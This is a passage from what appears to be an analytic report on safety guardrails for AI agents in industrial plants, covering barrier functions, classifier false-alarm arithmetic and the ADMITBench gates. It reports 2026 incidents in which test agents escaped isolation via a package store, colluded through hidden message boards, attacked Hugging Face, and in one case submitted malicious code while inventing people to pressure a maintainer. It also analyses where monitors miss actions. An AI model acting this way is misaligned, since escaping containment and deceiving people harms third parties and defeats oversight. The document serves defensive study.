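The switch has to happen while the backup can still prevent the harm. Hobbs and colleagues describe a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles an hour. It has not hit anything, so it has broken no limit, but braking can no longer prevent the crash. The monitor therefore has to keep the car out of every state in which braking would be too late, a much larger region than the wall.

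*Towards Safe World Models* (2026) points out that runtime assurance needs a backup and a condition for switching to it, so an alarm alone is not enough. A good backup is easier to find for some equipment than for others. A car can stop, but an aeroplane has to keep flying, so its backup might be to fly in a safe circle. Turning off the dosing pump prevents an overdose but leaves the town with untreated water, so the old program is a better backup than an off switch.

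The engineer also has to decide when the agent gets control back. If this happens as soon as the reading returns to normal, control may switch back and forth between the agent and the backup, which wears out equipment. A "latched" system keeps the backup in control until a separate condition is met, such as an operator's approval. Latching seems safer for an agent that might be following an attacker's instructions.

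### The control barrier condition

A Simplex monitor switches controllers abruptly. A control barrier function instead reduces a command by only as much as safety requires.

Take a tank with a floor area of 50 square metres and a limit of 10 metres. Let *x* be the state of the tank, here just its water level, and let *h(x)* be the distance left below the limit, so *h(x)* = 10 − level. The tank is safe while *h(x)* is at or above 0. The filter allows only actions that satisfy

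*dh/dt ≥ −αh(x)*

where *dh/dt* is how fast the remaining distance changes and *α* is a positive number that the engineer chooses. In plain terms, the water may approach the limit, but it has to approach more slowly as it gets closer.

When the water is at 9 metres, *h* is 1 metre. With *α* = 0.01 per second, this distance may shrink by at most 0.01 × 1 = 0.01 metres per second, so the level may rise no faster than that. Over 50 square metres, this limits the net inflow (water in minus water out) to 0.5 cubic metres per second.

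| Level | Distance left, *h* | Fastest permitted rise | Largest net inflow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 m | 1 m | 0.01 m/s | 0.5 m³/s |
| 9.9 m | 0.1 m | 0.001 m/s | 0.05 m³/s |
| 10 m | 0 m | 0 | 0 |

If an agent asks for a net inflow of 0.8 cubic metres per second at 9 metres, the filter reduces it to 0.5, but a request for 0.3 passes unchanged. *Large Language Models in the Loop* (2026) describes similar filters that adjust a language model's commands before they reach the equipment.

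Even an agent that always asks for the maximum can't overfill the tank, because the remaining distance then shrinks by only about 1% each second. If the level starts at 9 metres, the remaining distance is *e*^(−0.01*t*) metres after *t* seconds, which is 10 centimetres after 230 seconds and never zero. *Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019) gives the general proof that a controller obeying the condition keeps a system inside its safe set. It contrasts this condition with an earlier one that didn't let *h* decrease at all, which would make it impossible to fill the tank.

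The value of *α* has to suit the equipment. A valve that takes several minutes to close couldn't cut the inflow as quickly as this filter requires, so the engineer would choose a smaller *α* to make the filling slow down earlier.

### Wrong models and false readings

These guarantees apply to a mathematical model of the tank, and the real tank may differ. Suppose rain leaks in at 0.05 cubic metres per second and the filter's model omits it. The level then rises 0.001 metres per second faster than the model predicts. It can pass the limit and settle at 10.1 metres, where the filter's action lowers the water as fast as the rain raises it. Even this assumes that the town draws enough water for the filter to lower the level.

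*Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (2016) proves a general result that a system under disturbances stays within a somewhat enlarged version of the safe set. A sensible engineer would therefore leave a margin, for example by setting a tank's fill limit some way below the rim.

A margin is little help against a false reading. If the level sensor sticks at 9 metres, the filter keeps allowing 0.5 cubic metres per second, and the water rises the last metre in 100 seconds. An intruder who falsifies the reading would get the same result. *Towards Safe World Models* warns that a safety filter can repeat a planner's mistake if both use the same corrupted data. The chlorine safety system has its own sensor for this reason.

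Auto GCAS checks its own inputs, since a failed navigation unit could otherwise make it roll the aircraft upside down and pull towards the ground. Hobbs and colleagues mention checks for missing signals and for values outside a reasonable range. Neither would catch the stuck level sensor, because 9 metres is a reasonable value. Comparing the sensor with the flow meters would catch it, since the water level can't stay constant while more water flows in than out.

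A tank is also about the easiest process to model. Chlorine dosing is harder because chlorine reacts with whatever is in the river water, at a speed that depends on temperature, so a model that works in March may be wrong in August. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) lists real-time safety under changing dynamics as an open problem. Water towers and boilers change slowly enough for engineers to keep their models accurate. It is less clear that they could do so for a power grid, where every new solar farm changes the system's behaviour.

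### Harm inside the limits

A hard upper limit of 2 milligrams would stop the malicious dose of 3, but the intruder could then choose 0.5, which is permitted and leaves the water with half its usual disinfectant. They could also set the tank level to 1 metre before a hot weekend. The town may then run short of water, even though the value is ordinary and the valve moves normally. The engineer could raise the minimum tank level, but the operator would lose some settings used for legitimate work.

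Process limits don't prevent information theft. CISA and its partners warn that network diagrams, equipment inventories and descriptions of control logic have lasting value to attackers, and an agent with read-only access may be able to see all of these. Moving the AI behind a one-way link would protect a plant's pumps, but the link is designed to carry data out, so an intruder might still get the information needed for a later attack.

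*Silent Failures in Physical AI* (2026), a review of checks on robots and other autonomous machines, describes barrier functions as a strong tool for physical feasibility but only one part of a guardrail. It proposes combining them with evidence about the action's meaning and timing, the operating rules and the available fallback.

### ADMITBench

*ADMITBench* (Misra, Vyas and colleagues, August 2026) turns a similar combination into a test for language models that advise plant operators. Misra and colleagues argue that a model can diagnose a fault correctly and still recommend something dangerous, so the test grades the proposed action separately from the diagnosis. It runs offline and doesn't control a plant.

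Each plant has a profile that includes its procedures and a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. ADMITBench stores the safety case as a graph that a program can check. The model's advice becomes a record with the action, the evidence, the authority it relies on and a way to undo it. The record then goes through five gates in order. The right-hand column applies them to a proposal to raise the chlorine at the water plant to 3 milligrams.

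| Gate | What it checks | For the chlorine proposal |
|---|---|---|
| T0 | The record is complete and fits the safety case | The named pump exists |
| T1 | The evidence is available, current and consistent | The chlorine reading is recent, and there is a record of a main repair |
| T2 | The record addresses the hazard well enough to justify the action, or passes the decision upward | The proposal deals with the risk of an overdose |
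| T3 | Authority, procedure and reversibility | The agent may propose doses, and a procedure allows 3 after a repair |
| T4 | Physical consequences over a set period | Chlorine stays below 4 throughout |

The plant profile or the evaluator's settings fix the length of the T4 simulation, so a model can't shorten it to keep a delayed overflow out of the results. After the gates, T5 ranks the acceptable actions by usefulness, and T6 keeps a record for auditors.

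In ADMITBench, an action with a hard failure at any gate is ineligible and gets no score. An eligible action's score is weighted 15% for evidence, 15% for understanding the hazard, 20% for admissibility, 30% for consequences and 20% for usefulness. If these weights applied to every action, one that the agent had no authority to take could still score 0.8 out of 1 by doing perfectly on everything else. Ruling it out seems right for a plant, because being useful doesn't make an unauthorised dose acceptable.

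A model can have one of three levels of authority: advice only, proposals that a person must approve, or autonomous action within fixed bounds. It can't raise its own level on the grounds that the situation requires it. The correct answer can be to ask for verification, to hold, or to pass the decision to a person. In one test case, set at a distillation column, the model has to escalate because it lacks the authority to act.

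None of the gates requires a judgement about motive. If a planted sentence in the pump manual led the agent to propose 3 milligrams, the proposal would probably fail T1 or T3, because no repair was on record. An intruder who had also filed a false work order might get through, because the gates depend on the plant's records.

ADMITBench has no results for language models yet. Misra and colleagues list evaluations of leading models as future work, so nobody can use the benchmark to say how often a model that diagnoses correctly then recommends a bad action. The release covers two processes, a cooled chemical reactor and a distillation column, and the same project wrote both profiles. A mistake in a profile would produce the same wrong verdict every time.

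### Work that has to cross the limits

A hard range that ends at 2 would also block the operator's legitimate dose of 3 milligrams after a water main repair. Disinfecting a storage tank after cleaning can require far more than 4 milligrams, so the engineer would have to bypass the safety system. A hard range can also block a normal start-up, because an empty tank or a cold boiler is already outside its usual operating range.

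The designers of Auto GCAS had the same problem with pilots, who sometimes need to fly close to the ground. The system doesn't activate during landing or aerial refuelling, and the pilot can select a smaller safety margin for low flying or turn the system off. The designers ranked their requirements as "do no harm", then "do not interfere", then "prevent collisions". Hobbs and colleagues report that this order was critical to the system's acceptance. One pilot thought a single unnecessary pull-up would make pilots switch the system off.

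A water plant could likewise have separate limits for normal running, repair and start-up. But someone has to choose the mode, and an agent that can select "repair" can in effect give itself permission for 3 milligrams. It therefore still matters who authorised the action, though the question may arise only a few times a month rather than with every tool call. A person can review that few requests properly, which is a large practical gain.

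Changing limits while the process is running can cause problems too. If the large tank holds 9.9 metres when its limit drops to 9.5, *h* jumps to −0.4, and the filter requires the level to fall faster than the town may be able to drain it. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* also treats this as unsolved.

### When the safety system is the target

In June and August 2017, attackers used malware called Triton against the safety instrumented system of a petrochemical plant in the Middle East. According to the FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022), the attackers entered through the office network, crossed the OT network and gained complete remote control of the safety controllers. The US government attributes the malware to a Russian state research institute.

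Bugs in the malware caused several safety controllers to detect an anomaly, and the plant shut down automatically. Investigators found the malware while looking into the shutdown. If the malware had worked as intended, the plant could have kept running with safety equipment that the attackers controlled. A safety system does little from day to day, as Purdue cyberTAP's *The Triton Malware Attack* explains, so its owners might not notice it had stopped working until they needed it.

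Disabling a safety system doesn't by itself cause an explosion or an overdose, because the process also has to reach a dangerous state. To cause an overdose, an attacker at the water plant would need to control both the dosing controller and the safety system. Keeping the two separate therefore matters more than making either one more sophisticated, and giving an AI agent access to both would undo much of the benefit.

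The FBI recommends putting safety systems on an isolated network, with a one-way gateway for any application that needs their data. An agent that investigates shutdowns could use that data without being able to send anything back to the safety systems. The FBI also recommends that engineering workstations for safety controllers not be connected to any other network.

Triton worked on one controller model running particular software versions. The manufacturer fixed the weakness in 2018, but the FBI reported four years later that older versions were still in use and that attackers could design something similar for other brands. Specialist knowledge may also be less of an obstacle now, since the AI agents in the Booz Allen test that Townsend reported could navigate industrial systems they hadn't seen before.

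Some safety controllers have a physical key that must be in the "program" position before anyone can change their software. An AI agent cannot turn the key, but an engineer can forget to turn it back after a repair. The FBI advises owners to check the keys regularly and to show an alarm on the operator's screen whenever one is in the "program" position.

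## How often would such a classifier be wrong?

Physical limits stop a chlorine dose of 30 milligrams no matter who requests it, but commands within those limits still need to be checked. Any check that sorts them into benign and malicious counts as a classifier, including a language model. Vendors usually report a classifier's detection rate, which is the share of malicious actions it flags, and its false positive rate, which is the share of benign actions it flags. But an operator looking at an alarm needs to know the chance that it is true. That chance depends heavily on the base rate, the share of all actions that are malicious.

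### Rare attacks and false alarms

Suppose a large utility's agents take 100,000 actions a day and one action in a million is malicious, or about one every ten days. A classifier that detects 99% of malicious actions and wrongly flags 0.1% of benign actions would raise about 100 false alarms a day and one true alarm roughly every ten days, so about one alarm in 1,000 would be true.

The general formula, with *b* for the base rate, *d* for the detection rate and *f* for the false positive rate, is

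*share of alarms that are true = bd / (bd + (1 − b)f)*

Keeping detection at 99% and changing only the false positive rate gives these results:

| False positive rate | False alarms per day | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,000 | 0.01% |
| 0.1% | 100 | 0.1% |
| 0.01% | 10 | 1% |
| 0.001% | 1 | 9% |
| 0.0001% (one in a million) | 0.1 | 50% |

For half the alarms to be true, the false positive rate must fall to about one in a million, the same as the base rate. Raising the detection rate hardly helps, because even perfect detection would add only about one true alarm every three years.

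Axelsson made this argument about computer networks in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000). The fallacy is judging an alarm by the detector's accuracy and forgetting how rare the event is. Axelsson's example was a small office network with 100,000 events and two intrusions a day. With a false positive rate of one in 100,000, about two-thirds of the alarms would be true if the detector caught every intrusion, and 58% if it caught only 70% of them. With a false positive rate of 0.1%, only about 2% of the alarms would be true.

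Axelsson also asked how many false alarms a person would tolerate. Nobody had tested this for intrusion detection, so Axelsson turned to research on control rooms in power stations, paper mills and steel mills. It suggested that most operators stop trusting a device well before half of its alarms are false. That research is old, but it concerns people much like the operator at the water plant.

The one-in-a-million base rate is an assumption. Nobody knows the real figure for agents in industrial plants, and it probably varies a lot, since a hijacked agent might send dozens of malicious calls in an hour after years without any. The number of false alarms also depends on how many actions the agent takes. The maintenance agent at the small water plant made 6,000 calls in six months, or about 33 a day. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, that is one false alarm a month, which the engineer can easily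 investigate. But still only one alarm in 1,000 would be true, so she would wait more than 80 years for a true one and might stop looking carefully long before that.

A utility can raise the share of alarms that are true by using the same classifier to check fewer actions. Suppose 1,000 of the 100,000 daily actions are writes to controllers, and all the malicious actions are among them. If the classifier checks only the writes, false alarms fall to one a day and 9% of alarms are true. But it would no longer look for an agent that steals network diagrams, because stealing them needs only read access. Evidence from other checks can also narrow down which actions to examine. If one action in 100 is malicious once an agent has touched a decoy, about 91% of the classifier's alarms on those actions would be true, assuming it doesn't make more mistakes on them than on other actions.

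### Interruptions in long tasks

False positives add up over a task. If each step has a 0.1% chance of being wrongly blocked, and the errors are independent, a 200-step task has a 0.999²⁰⁰ ≈ 82% chance of finishing without a wrongful block, so the classifier interrupts about 18% of such tasks. At the rate of 0.4% per step that Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports, it would interrupt about 55%. To interrupt no more than 1% of 200-step tasks, the classifier could wrongly block only about one step in 20,000.

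Real errors are unlikely to be independent. A classifier that wrongly blocks one program upload will probably block the next, so the errors will affect fewer tasks than this calculation predicts, but those tasks may never finish. An interruption also does more harm in some tasks than in others. Anthropic points out that after a false block in its coding product, the agent only has to retry once, because it can usually find another way to do the job. An agent that has muted the chlorine alarm and is halfway through replacing the dosing program may have no other safe way to finish.

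### When a block is worth its cost

Since every classifier makes some mistakes, the plant has to decide how suspicious an action must be before the gateway blocks it. Let *p* be the probability that an action is malicious, *C_block* the cost of blocking a benign action, and *C_miss* the cost of letting a malicious one through. The expected cost of each choice is:

- block: (1 − *p*) × *C_block*
- allow: *p* × *C_miss*

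Blocking is cheaper when *p* × *C_miss* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *C_block*. Rearranging this gives the threshold:

*block when p > C_block / (C_block + C_miss)*

If a wrongful block costs $50,000 in lost production and a missed attack costs $10 million, the threshold is 50,000 / 10,050,000, or about 0.5%. The gateway should therefore block an action that is 99% likely to be benign. This assumes that blocking a malicious action costs nothing and always prevents the damage. Both assumptions favor blocking.

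At the large utility, one in 1,000 alarms is true, so a flagged action has a 0.1% chance of being malicious, which is below the 0.5% threshold. Blocking 1,000 flagged actions would cost about $50 million and prevent one loss of $10 million. On these figures, the utility should let a flagged action through unless it has other evidence that the action is malicious. Blocking would save money if the false positive rate were below about 0.02%, or if the classifier checked only writes, where 9% of alarms are true.

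*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* describes the same dilemma for ordinary computer networks. Acting on every alarm is costly, but ignoring the alarms makes the detector useless. Holding an action for approval is often cheaper than either. If a hold costs $50 of the operator's time, the same formula gives a threshold of about 0.0005%, and holding all 1,000 flagged actions costs $50,000. That money is very well spent if the operator can recognise the one malicious action among them, but wasted if they approve everything.

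A plant's threshold differs from an office's because the costs differ. Blocking an office agent from deleting a file might cost $20 of an employee's working time, while letting it delete the wrong file might cost $500 to restore the backup. The office's threshold is therefore 20 / 520, or nearly 4%. The plant should block at a probability about eight times lower.

But some plant commands need a much higher threshold. Suppose an agent sends an emergency stop to a chemical reactor. Blocking a genuine stop could cost $5 million, while allowing a malicious one would spoil a batch worth $100,000. The gateway should then block the stop only if it is more than 98% likely to be malicious. A single threshold for the whole plant would be dangerous because the commands that do the most harm when an attacker sends them aren't always the cheapest to block.

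### Why a score of 99% may mean very little

The formula requires a probability, and a classifier's score may not be one. If a classifier is calibrated, about five in 1,000 of the actions it scores at 0.5% will turn out to be malicious. If one in 1,000 or 20 in 1,000 are malicious instead, the gateway will make the wrong decision even if the classifier ranks the actions in the right order.

The mix of training examples can cause a large error of this kind. Developers often train and test on data in which about half the examples are malicious. Suppose a classifier calibrated on such data gives a program upload a score of 99%. The odds that the upload is malicious are then 99 to 1, but only if half of all uploads are malicious. The plant can only guess the real base rate. If it is one in a million, the odds fall to about 99 in a million, or 0.01%, which is far below the 0.5% threshold. If it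 is one in 10,000, the same score means a probability of about 1%, and the gateway should block the upload.

Checking the calibration is also hard. A plant would need thousands of actions with scores near 0.5%, and someone would have to find out which few were malicious. A benchmark's accuracy figure doesn't measure calibration, since it is usually just the share of actions that fell on the correct side of one cut-off.

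### What agent guardrails have scored

Most published tests report false positive rates far above 0.1%. *AgentDoG 1.5* used ATBench, a collection of 1,000 records of agents using tools, 497 of them unsafe. Its guardrail reads a whole record and gives one verdict. *ToolSafe* (Mou, Xue and colleagues, 2026) used a task closer to a gateway's. Its guardrail, TS-Guard, judges each tool call before it runs, using the request and the steps so far. The test covered 7,188 calls from three existing collections: ASB and AgentDojo, which include prompt injections, and AgentHarm, which has harmful requests from users. The table also includes auto mode's results from Anthropic's own test and from the outside test on ambiguous tasks.

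The false positive rates for ATBench and for Mou and colleagues' three collections follow from the published accuracy, precision and detection figures.

| Guardrail | Test | Detection rate | False positive rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDoG 1.5, most accurate version | ATBench, whole records | 76% | 19% | *AgentDoG 1.5* |
| GPT-5.4 as a judge | ATBench, whole records | 87% | 40% | *AgentDoG 1.5* |
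| TS-Guard | ASB, single calls | 94% | 4% | Mou and colleagues |
| TS-Guard | AgentDojo, single calls | 89% | 7% | Mou and colleagues |
| TS-Guard | AgentHarm, single calls | 97% | 46% | Mou and colleagues |
| GPT-4o as a judge | AgentDojo, single calls | 100% | 62% | Mou and colleagues |
| Auto mode | Real coding work | 83% | 0.4% | Anthropic |
| Auto mode | Deliberately ambiguous tasks | 19% | 20% | BestHub |

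About 80% of AgentDoG 1.5's alarms on ATBench were true, but half of ATBench's records are unsafe. At a plant with a base rate of one in a million, the same detection and false positive rates would mean that only about four alarms in a million were true. TS-Guard's best false positive rate, 4%, would mean 4,000 false alarms a day at the large utility and an interruption in almost every 200-step task. GPT-5.4 and GPT-4o are no longer leading models, and newer ones may well do better, but they would have to improve enormously to reach a false positive rate of 0.1%.

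The false positive rate also varies by task. TS-Guard wrongly flagged 4% of benign calls in ASB and 46% in AgentHarm. It had trained on other parts of ASB, which may have lowered its rate there. The AgentHarm figure comes from only 206 benign calls. TS-Guard also checks whether the user's request is harmful, so it may tend to flag innocent steps in a harmful task. Auto mode's rate was 0.4% on real work and 20% on the ambiguous tasks. A utility therefore can't assume a vendor's false positive rate will hold for agents that control pumps and valves.

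Auto mode's 0.4% false alarm rate is probably the most useful figure in the table because it comes from real work, although it would still mean 400 false alarms a day at the large utility. The 83% detection rate is much less certain because it was measured on only 52 real overeager actions, and the true share of missed actions could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. On 1,000 artificial attempts to steal data, auto mode missed 5.7%.

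In August, Anthropic reported a larger test in which 1,053 paid professional testers each saw one dangerous command among ordinary permission requests. The testers stopped 13.6% of the dangerous commands, and auto mode blocked 89% of them. Anthropic also had Apollo Research, a safety firm, plant artificial attacks in records of coding work. Auto mode missed 12% of these attacks before Anthropic improved it and 7% afterwards. Anthropic warns against reading the 7% as the miss rate on real work, and still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure.

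Tests that grade an action by its consequences have produced similar results. For *WebGuard* (Zheng, Liao and colleagues, 2025), trained annotators labelled 4,939 actions on 193 websites as safe, low-risk or high-risk. They rated adding an item to a shopping cart as low-risk, for example, and posting a public review as high-risk. Leading models of the time, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, chose the right label less than 60% of the time and recognised less than 60% of the high-risk actions. Training a small model on the data raised its accuracy from 37% to 80% and its detection of high-risk actions from 20% to 76%. Zheng and colleagues consider this inadequate for high-stakes use, noting that even 95% detection would let through one risky action in 20.

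Koch (2026), in *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls*, reports that no agent scored above 60% for safety on Agent-SafetyBench, which tests the agents themselves. In *AgentDoG 1.5*, safety training raised a small agent's score from 34% to 59%, but the share of ordinary tasks it completed on another benchmark fell from 77% to 53%. These scores suggest that the base rate depends on what the guardrail looks for. Attacks may be one action in a million, while unauthorised actions that an agent takes by mistake could be far more common. A guardrail that looks for missing authorisation would then have a larger share of true alarms than one that looks for malice.

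### Guardrails that rarely object, and ones that object too often

A guardrail can get a low false positive rate by flagging very little. *Privacy-Preserving Topology-Guided Safety for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Federated Graph Learning* (2026) tested several guardrails on groups of agents that debate the answers to maths, science and coding questions. Qwen3Guard, a model built to moderate text, blocked no benign debates, but in Mou and colleagues' test, a version of the same size caught only 1.7% of the unsafe calls on AgentDojo. A general language model acting as judge blocked between 17% and 54% of the benign debates. Its output was only yes or no, so users couldn't raise a threshold to reduce the false alarms.

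Prompt injection detectors vary even more. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) tested them on harmless text that tools had returned to agents and found false positive rates from zero to over 90%. ProtectAI v2 flagged 30.1% of the harmless tool outputs on AgentDojo, enough to stop 69.1% of the tasks, and 66.9% on a second benchmark, whose tools return structured data. It flagged only 0.5% of ordinary web pages and 1.2% of emails. Wolf Defender flagged 0.9% of the AgentDojo outputs and none on the second benchmark. A water plant's tools return readings and error codes, which are more like the structured data than like email, so a detector that rarely flags harmless email could be useless there.

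False positives also reduce the amount of work an agent finishes. *AgentGuard* (2026) describes guardrails for coding agents that cut the share of runs with abnormal actions from 69.0% to 26.7%. They also led to excessive refusals in 19.3% of runs, and completion of the benign work fell from 49% to 42%, but the share of runs that met every requirement, including safety, rose from 21.7% to 35.0%. That looks like a good trade for software development, but it might not be for a plant that depends on the benign work being done.

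*StepGuard* (2026) reports that 43.6% of the false positives from another guardrail that checks single steps were benign uses of sensitive tools. At a plant, almost every tool that can write to a controller is sensitive.

### Scores on industrial test beds

The agent benchmarks mostly cover email, banking, websites and code. Research on industrial anomaly detection is closer to the water plant, because it uses readings from physical equipment. Its best-known test bed is SWaT (Secure Water Treatment), a small working treatment plant that the Singapore University of Technology and Design built for security research. A widely used recording covers seven days of normal running, which detectors use as their baseline, and four days in which researchers attacked the plant.

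Work on SWaT has shown that such detectors can flag attacks that disturb the process, for instance because a tank's reported level no longer matches the flow in and out. Papers often report scores above 0.9 on F1, a measure that combines missed attacks and false alarms. But a scoring method called point adjustment inflates many of those scores. If a detector flags even one reading during an attack, point adjustment counts every reading in that attack as detected, while false alarms still count one reading at a time.

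A detector that flags readings at random can still flag at least one reading in almost every attack. Suppose the plant records one reading a second, each attack lasts ten minutes, and attacks fill 12% of the recording, about the share in SWaT's four days of attacks. If the detector flags 1% of readings, the chance that it flags at least one of an attack's 600 readings is 1 − 0.99⁶⁰⁰, or 99.8%.

| Measure | Each reading scored separately | With point adjustment |
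|---|---|---|
| Share of attack readings credited as detected | 1% | 99.8% |
| Share of flagged readings counted as true | 12% | 93% |
| F1 | 0.02 | 0.96 |

A detector that guesses at random would therefore get a score that looks like excellent research. It would also flag 864 separate seconds on every normal day, which no operator would tolerate.

Once a detector raises one alarm during an attack, point adjustment credits it for every reading in that attack, including those before the alarm. If an intruder overfills a tank for ten minutes and the alarm sounds in the last second, the detector gets full credit, though that alarm is too late for a guardrail that has to act before a valve moves. It is reasonable not to penalize a detector for missing the rest of an attack after the first alarm, since an operator needs only one to start investigating. Scoring every reading separately is also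 flawed, because one ten-hour attack counts as much as sixty ten-minute ones. A fairer report would give the number of attacks detected, the time from the start of each attack to the first alarm, and the number of false alarms per day.

Even fair scores from SWaT would be hard to apply to a working plant, because attacks make up so much of the recording. Suppose a detector catches 90% of attack readings and wrongly flags 1% of normal ones. About 92% of the readings it flagged in the SWaT recording would belong to real attacks, compared with about 0.009% at a plant where one reading in a million belongs to an attack.

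The hackfest researchers did not count alarms about possible natural faults as false, which suits an operator who wants to know about every fault. But a gateway that locks out the operator's account whenever a sensor sticks would be a nuisance, and its false positive rate should include those lockouts.

### Missing evidence from working plants

The labels in agent benchmarks are also open to dispute. *TACT-Bench* (2026) examined what two guardrails had blocked in 1,242 benign episodes each. Tool-Guard intervened in 2.6% of them, which would be its false positive rate if every episode with an intervention counted as an error. But every call it blocked was unauthorised, so it made no mistakes by the benchmark's own definition. Policy-Guard intervened in 24.7%. Of the 374 calls it blocked, 52 were unauthorised, 175 were authorised but held until the agent completed a step such as asking for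 confirmation, and 147 were authorised but never let through. Those 147 calls fell in 8.1% of the episodes, and nearly all of those episodes failed. Policy-Guard's error rate could be 24.7% if every episode with an intervention counts, or 8.1% if only those with authorised calls that were never let through count.

Real attacks are too rare to give a reliable detection rate. Most of the malicious examples in these tests are artificial, chosen or generated by researchers based on their ideas of what an attack looks like. Plants can stage attacks on a simulator or test bed, but a simulated pump has no worn bearing and no operator who changes three settings in a hurry after a water main breaks. False positive rates would be much easier to measure than detection rates, but vendors and operators have published few from live industrial sites. A utility can run a classifier for months without letting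 it block anything and have an engineer check each alarm. Since attacks are so rare, nearly every alarm would be a false positive.

The main obstacle to demonstrating a low false-positive rate is the number of benign actions needed. *Architectural Obsolescence of Unhardened Agentic-AI Runtimes* (2026) calculates that a check with no false positives in 10,000 samples could still have a false-positive rate of up to about 0.04%, at 95% confidence. At the large utility, that could mean up to 40 false alarms a day. To show a rate below one in a million by the same method, a classifier would have to judge nearly four million benign actions without a false alarm. The large utility's agents produce that many in less than six weeks, but the small water plant would need more than 300 years. After a year of calls with no false alarms, the small plant could show only that the rate was below about 0.03%,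 which is still above the 0.02% at which blocking became worthwhile in the cost example.

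## Why do these classifiers fail?

A miss rate is an average, so it doesn't show which actions a classifier misses. A gateway that misses 5% of malicious commands might miss them at random. Or it might catch every malicious command that passes through it, while the missed 5% all come from an old laptop in the pump house that bypasses it. The second case is more dangerous, because an intruder who finds the laptop gets through every time, but it is also easier to fix if somebody knows about the laptop.

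Most errors at the water plant would probably come from one of seven causes.

| Cause | Example at the water plant |
|---|---|
| The action never reaches the monitor | A laptop writes directly to the dosing controller |
| Missing context | Nobody has filed the work order for a repair |
| Valid credentials, wrong purpose | An agent with the right to upload programs installs an untested one |
| Harm spread over many steps or agents | Ten agents each raise the dose slightly |
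| A stale baseline | A new river pump runs faster than the old one ever did |
| Errors shared with the agent | The same planted sentence misleads the agent and the monitor |
| A slow or unavailable monitor | The cloud service that checks commands is down |

Plant operators publish very little about guardrail failures. The best records come from two incidents in 2026 in which AI agents did things that neither an operator nor an attacker had asked for. These incidents are good evidence of how monitoring breaks down, but neither involved a plant, so they can't show how often it would break down at a water utility.

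### Two incidents in 2026

In July, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The test, called ExploitGym, measures whether an agent can exploit one particular weakness in a piece of software. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone and without internet access, but all of them could install software from a package store called Artifactory. Agents that were stuck on their tasks discovered they could leave each other messages there. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the evaluation organisation METR, counts about 1,200 agents that sent more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. About 700 of them joined the attack. They seem mainly to have wanted to learn how ExploitGym would score them.

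OpenAI's technical report on the incident shows that the company had several earlier chances to stop it.

| When | What was visible | What people noticed and did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Messages between agents, and forbidden internet access | An internal team observed both |
| 27 June | Agents scanning the research network | After an alert, responders traced the scan to an ExploitGym run and found the message board. On-call staff advised that the run need not stop |
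| 4–7 July | A crash of the package store under the agents' traffic | Responders found signs of an administrator-level break-in and rebuilt the store. Tests resumed on 7 July |
| 8–13 July | A new message board, then the attack on Hugging Face | OpenAI did not detect the attack. Hugging Face locked the agents out on 13 July |
| 19–20 July | Unusual use of the store's credentials | After an alert, OpenAI stopped the tests and connected its agents with the break-in |

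Some staff therefore knew about the message board on 27 June. But according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders who handled the crash a week later did not know that the board existed or why it mattered. On 17 July, after Hugging Face had announced the break-in, OpenAI contacted the company as an ordinary customer to ask whether its own data was affected.

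The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had a smaller incident in the same month. It was testing how well seven models could attack a simulated network, with internet access on and the developers' cyber safeguards off. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs. In ten of them, an agent took action against real people or organisations. Nine of the ten were among the 43 runs of Claude Mythos 5, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst case, an agent submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and invented several people to press the maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused.

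This activity began on 25 July. The proposed code was on a public website, and AISI had a record of every run, but it had no monitor built to watch the runs as they happened. On the morning of 28 July, its general security monitoring flagged data leaving through an anonymity network. Staff found the malicious code and stopped every run within an hour of the alert.

### Actions outside the monitor's view

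A classifier can't flag an action that never reaches it. The guardscope study showed this for the different routes out of one computer, but a monitor can also miss whole groups of agents. Before July, OpenAI had monitors that read its models' reasoning, the text a model writes before it acts. They covered many of its training runs and most of its internal coding work, but not the ExploitGym tests.

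Anthropic found a similar gap in its own records. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a scan of about 141,000 transcripts from security tests in which Claude might have reached the internet. The scan found three cases of unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. A fourth case, from January, was in a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access, but the search for relevant transcripts had left that set out, so even a perfect classifier would have missed it. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no further cases as serious as these four.

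The best remedy is to start from the equipment instead of a list of agents. The utility can configure its network so that the dosing controller accepts commands only from the SCADA server, then investigate any traffic from elsewhere. This would expose the laptop in the pump house the first time somebody used it.

An agent can still get out through a permitted route. OpenAI's agents had no direct connection to the internet, but they got out through the package store, which was connected because it had to download software. At a water plant, the server that distributes software updates could provide a similar way out, as could the server that copies old readings to the office. Each needs its own limits, so an engineer has to remember that it exists and think about what else it could do.

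OpenAI says that its current reasoning monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. That is plausible, but OpenAI has since improved its monitoring techniques with this incident in mind. The outside investigators have not confirmed the claim, and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, notes that the effectiveness of safeguards was outside their scope.

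### Missing context

If a repair isn't recorded, the operator's legitimate dose of 3 milligrams can look like an intruder's. The contractor's login in Illinois looked like an intruder's because a phone call hadn't been recorded.

Missing context can also make a serious incident look routine. On 5 July, OpenAI's responders had clear evidence that agents had taken over the package store. They closed the weakness the agents had used, removed the exposed credentials and rebuilt the store, which would have been a sensible response to a flaw in one product. But another team had information that agents had been exchanging messages and reaching the internet since May. If the responders had known this, they might well have kept the tests off for longer.

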